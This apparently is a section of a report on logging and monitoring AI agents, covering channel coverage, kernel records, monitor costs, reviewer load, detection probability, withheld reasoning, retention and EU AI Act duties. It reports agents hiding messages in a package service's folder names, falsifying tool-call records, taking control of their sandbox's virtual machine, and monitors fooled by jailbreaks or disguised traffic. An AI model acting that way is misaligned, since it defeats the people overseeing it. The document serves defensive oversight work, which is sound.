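1. A complete list of channels, including services that agents share. OpenAI's agents exchanged messages through a service meant for software packages. They had been writing files, but after OpenAI rebuilt the service in July they put their messages in folder names, according to OpenAI. A list that mentioned only files would already have been out of date.
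2. A record of every field, stored where the agent cannot change it. Some agents in the OpenAI incident falsified their recorded tool calls. The traces were also incomplete because workspaces had reset or runs had ended early, as Charnock, Williams and colleagues report in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). Copying each event to another machine immediately would reduce such losses.
3. Attribution of every event to one agent, which the shared credential at OpenAI prevented. The agent must also be unable to change its recorded identity. In a pilot assessment of Anthropic's monitoring in March 2026, METR found that changing one setting made agent traffic look as if it came from a different source, so a monitor was much less likely to read it.
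4. Checks that can interpret each format, such as the scanned letter in the mortgage client's file. These checks also have to withstand the text they read. In the same pilot, simple jailbreaks reliably fooled Anthropic's monitors, even when METR had warned the monitor about the attack. Each extra field that a monitor reads gives an attacker another place to put such text.
5. A way to join events across runs. At OpenAI, one agent could find a credential and another could use it, so neither trace contained the whole sequence.
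6. An alarm when logging stops, which could have exposed the missing flags on Anthropic's contractor platforms much sooner. OpenAI is adding automatic probes that regularly test its own controls.
7. People with authority to act. OpenAI's responders identified the agents' messages on 27 June but let the evaluation continue.
8. A published measure of coverage by field as well as by volume. OpenAI's 99.9 percent described internal coding traffic and left out the evaluations where the break-in began.

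The fifth requirement applies to permissions as well as investigations. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes a user who authorises the purchase of one item. If the main agent delegates the task to two other agents and allows each to buy one item, they can buy two items without either exceeding its limit. A check has to reserve the single permitted purchase for one agent before either buys anything.

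Listing every channel is the hardest requirement. Lampson doubted in 1973 that any rigorous method could find them all, and the later cases give no reason to think otherwise. But a firm can keep comparing its list with what its machines do.

### Recording at the operating-system level

Kernel records cover nearly everything an agent's processes do on a computer but lack message content, which a gateway can supply. A firm could therefore match the two sets of records. A connection that appears only in the kernel records points to a channel that the gateway does not cover. If a trace contains a command but the kernel recorded no matching activity, the command may never have run on that machine.

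Lower-level controls can cover paths that checks in the agent's own software miss. Zhou and Zhang cite ceLLMate, which intercepts a browser's web requests, and AgentBound, which confines the processes of MCP servers. Translating rules into the terms these controls use is difficult. A rule such as "buy one item" has to become a rule about particular web requests, and an error in the translation can block ordinary work or allow an extra purchase.

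Recording alone should delay an agent less than Flowsh does, because the system does not have to hold back and check each command's effects.

A kernel can record only what happens on its own machine, so its records would still not include the calendar company's invitations. Agents can also gain access to the recorder. OpenAI reports that on 9 July two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine that contained their sandbox. A sensor on that machine would have been unreliable from then on, so the firm also needs records from the surrounding network.

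### Computing and storage

*The Agent Knew* (2026) compares the computation an agent needs for one turn with the computation a second model, Qwen3.8-27B, needs to check the resulting action. The second model used 4 to 8 times as much computation as the agent. When the agent was a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token, the second model used 41 to 64 times as much.

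One check took 33 seconds on an H100 processor, while the agents took 5.8 to 30 seconds per turn. Checking 24 actions together reduced the processor time to 3.2 seconds per action. If the processor costs $3 an hour, checking a million actions this way would cost about $2,700. For many firms, the delay would probably be a bigger obstacle than the price, at least with a monitor of this size.

*The Agent Knew* describes a method that needs less computation than the monitor. It uses the agent's internal state to estimate whether the next action will be unauthorised, a calculation that takes less than 20 microseconds. In a test that pressured agents to keep permissions out of their reasoning, the rate of eventual violations was 45 percent with no check, 22 percent with the internal method and 19 percent with the monitor. But only the organisation that runs a model can read its internal state,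 so the mortgage firm could not use this method with a closed model rented from another company.

Storage is cheap by comparison. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for security incidents. If each took up 100 kilobytes, they would total about 48 terabytes and cost less than $1,000 a month to store at a monthly rate of two cents per gigabyte. Screenshots and repeated copies of the same conversation could multiply that cost, but a firm can avoid the copies by storing only what each step adds.

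### False alarms and reviewers' time

People can review far less agent traffic than computers can store. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) compares Anthropic's published figures for its most-used internal platform and finds that monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people review about 50. The monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, so the platform produces roughly 50 to 100 million a week, and people read at most about one in a million.

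If a reviewer needed five minutes for each flag, 100,000 flags would take more than 8,300 hours, or about 208 people working full-time for a week. Automatic filtering is unavoidable at this volume. But nobody sees the real problems that a filter discards, and Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic sometimes updates its filters without measuring how many real problems the new version discards.

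A sudden increase in flags could overwhelm the reviewers. Pistillo and colleagues consider an incident that produces 5,000 flags, which would take almost two years to review at 50 a week. The company could assign more people in an emergency, but it would have to find reviewers who understood the systems involved.

Quick review also does not guarantee a quick response. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run stopped two and a half hours after that. Almost 90 percent of the delay came after the person started reviewing, so a faster monitor would have made little difference. Rules that let the reviewer pause the run immediately might have saved much more time, but they would also interrupt harmless work whenever the monitor was wrong.

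### Measuring coverage from end to end

*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), examines how companies test the monitors that review their agents' finished work. Anthropic and OpenAI use synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain harmful actions. The paper finds that outsiders cannot judge the whole process from the companies' published results. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag a synthetic attack, but not how often the attack gets through later filters and reaches a person.

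GovAI recommends that companies publish:

- the share of model outputs that they monitor, for each type of use;
- the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review;
- the share of those that reviewers escalate;
- the time between an attack and its detection.

It also recommends making synthetic attacks resemble real ones, because easy examples would make the second and third figures look too good. Anthropic's sampling rates partly provide the first figure.

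These measures matter because losses multiply. For a given kind of harmful action, the chance of catching it is

*P* = *r* × *m* × *d* × *k* × *h*,

where *r* is the share of such actions that the firm records and *m* is the share of those that a monitor reads. The monitor flags a share *d* of what it reads, later filters keep a share *k* of those flags, and reviewers recognise a share *h* of what reaches them. Suppose a firm records 99 percent of actions, reads 25 percent of the records and flags 80 percent of the harmful ones it reads. If filters keep half of these and reviewers recognise 90 percent of the rest, *P* is about 9 percent. The firm could truthfully advertise 99 percent coverage.

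Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring the result directly by planting known faults throughout agents' work and counting how many get past both monitors and people. Airport security already does something similar by adding images of fictitious weapons to X-ray screens. The test may overstate real detection, because people and models behave differently when they suspect a test, but it would still provide a number that nobody has published. OpenAI acknowledged in March that it could not yet confidently measure how much its monitoring misses in real traffic, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand.

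Publishing *P* for each field would show whether monitoring works equally well on messages, tool arguments and images. A single average could hide a complete failure on one of them.

### Reasoning that providers withhold

Companies that develop models can monitor their agents' full chains of thought, but their customers often cannot. OpenAI chose not to show customers the raw chain of thought when it released its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024. Anthropic's Claude 4 models, released in 2025, returned summaries of their reasoning. One reason providers withhold the full text is the risk that competitors will train their own models on it.

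Charnock and colleagues cite a METR study in which access to reasoning raised monitors' average catch rate from 52 to 80 percent. A customer who cannot see the reasoning may therefore catch much less with the same monitor than the developer does. The customer can ask the provider to check the reasoning and report only a verdict, but then has to trust a check it cannot inspect.

Even developers cannot assume the reasoning will stay informative. A technical error at Anthropic caused training rewards to depend partly on written reasoning in 8 percent of episodes. Such rewards can teach a model to write whatever reasoning scores well.

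### The case against recording everything

A complete trace of the mortgage firm's assistant would contain every client file the assistant opened. The firm would have a second copy of its most sensitive data, probably in a system that engineers use to debug software. A thief who got into that system could take years of records at once, along with any passwords that tools had returned.

Monitoring also exposes employees' and clients' information to more readers. OpenAI limits this by passing its staff only the interactions that look problematic. The monitor still reads everything, and the firm has to protect the stored records.

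Some customers sign zero-retention contracts, under which the model provider does not keep their prompts and outputs after processing them. The provider can still run a guardrail during the request, but it cannot search old conversations when it discovers a new kind of attack. These customers can store their own traces, but they then become responsible for both security and later investigations.

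A shorter retention period limits the damage from a theft, but it also reduces the chance of discovering an old fault. If Anthropic had deleted transcripts after six months, roughly the first five months of the contractor conversations would have been gone when it found the missing classifiers. Its search in August would also have missed the security incident from January.

A sensible compromise is to keep full content briefly in a separate encrypted store and a smaller record for longer. The smaller record could include the tool's name, the agent's identity, the recipient and the data's labels. It could show that data from Dana Reyes's file had gone to a broker, but not what an invitation said about her. Passwords and API keys rarely help an investigator, so the recorder can remove them before storing anything.

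### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act includes logging duties that do not apply yet. As adopted in 2024, Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial changes, and monitor the system in use. Articles 19 and 26 require the system's provider and the organisation using it to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

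These duties would have started on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as assessing creditworthiness. An amendment in July postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For high-risk systems built into regulated products, they now start on 2 August 2028, according to the law firm VdA. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that technical standards and national supervision arrangements were late, which made compliance harder than expected.

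Even then, these rules would probably not cover the mortgage firm's assistant, because it only summarises files and books meetings. They would cover an agent that assessed whether clients could repay a loan. The Act also excludes research and testing before a system reaches the market, so Article 12 would probably not have covered the OpenAI evaluations.

For most systems, Article 12 does not specify which fields to record. A log that records the time and name of each tool call might satisfy it, even if the log omits the argument that contained private data. The General Data Protection Regulation limits how long organisations may keep personal data, so a firm has to justify both what it records and when it deletes those records.

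California's SB 53 covers AI companies' internal use of their own models. Charnock and colleagues note that it requires frontier developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from this use, normally every three months. These summaries are much less detailed than logs.

### How label tracking and monitoring divide the work

Label tracking can stop a forbidden transfer, such as the one in the Copilot case, before it happens. But it enforces only the rules somebody has written, on the channels somebody has listed. Srikumar argues in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale* that constraints depend on designers being able to predict failures, and monitoring is meant for the ones they cannot predict.

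The deletion of the jobs may have been that kind of failure. Anthropic believes, but cannot confirm, that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake. If so, everything it had read could have been trustworthy, in which case a rule requiring a trusted context would have allowed the deletions. A monitor that compared the jobs' owners with the agent's task might have caught such a mistake, but it would have had to do so before the deletion ran to prevent the loss.

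Restrictions can also disappear between components that each work correctly. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user allows an agent to send a summary to Alice. The system converts this permission into a credential for sending e-mail, and the mail service then accepts a message to Bob because the credential is valid. They express the missing requirement as

α(ℰ(*M*(*P*))) ⊆ ⟦*P*⟧.

Here *P* is the approved policy and *M*(*P*) is the set of credentials and rules that implement it. ℰ gives the effects those controls allow, and α describes these effects in the policy's terms. The condition requires the policy to permit every effect the controls allow. Sending the summary to Bob violates this condition. Even if nobody has checked the condition in advance, a monitor can compare the messages sent with the user's original permission.

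Labels can also reduce the amount of monitoring needed. Suppose a company has a million agent runs a week, and 30,000 of them combine untrusted and confidential data. It could monitor all of those and a random 0.2 percent of the rest, for a total of 31,940 runs, or about 3 percent of the traffic. The random sample is necessary because some sources will be mislabeled. If the monitor finds client data in a folder marked public, the company can correct the label, and the policy will then protect that folder in every later run.
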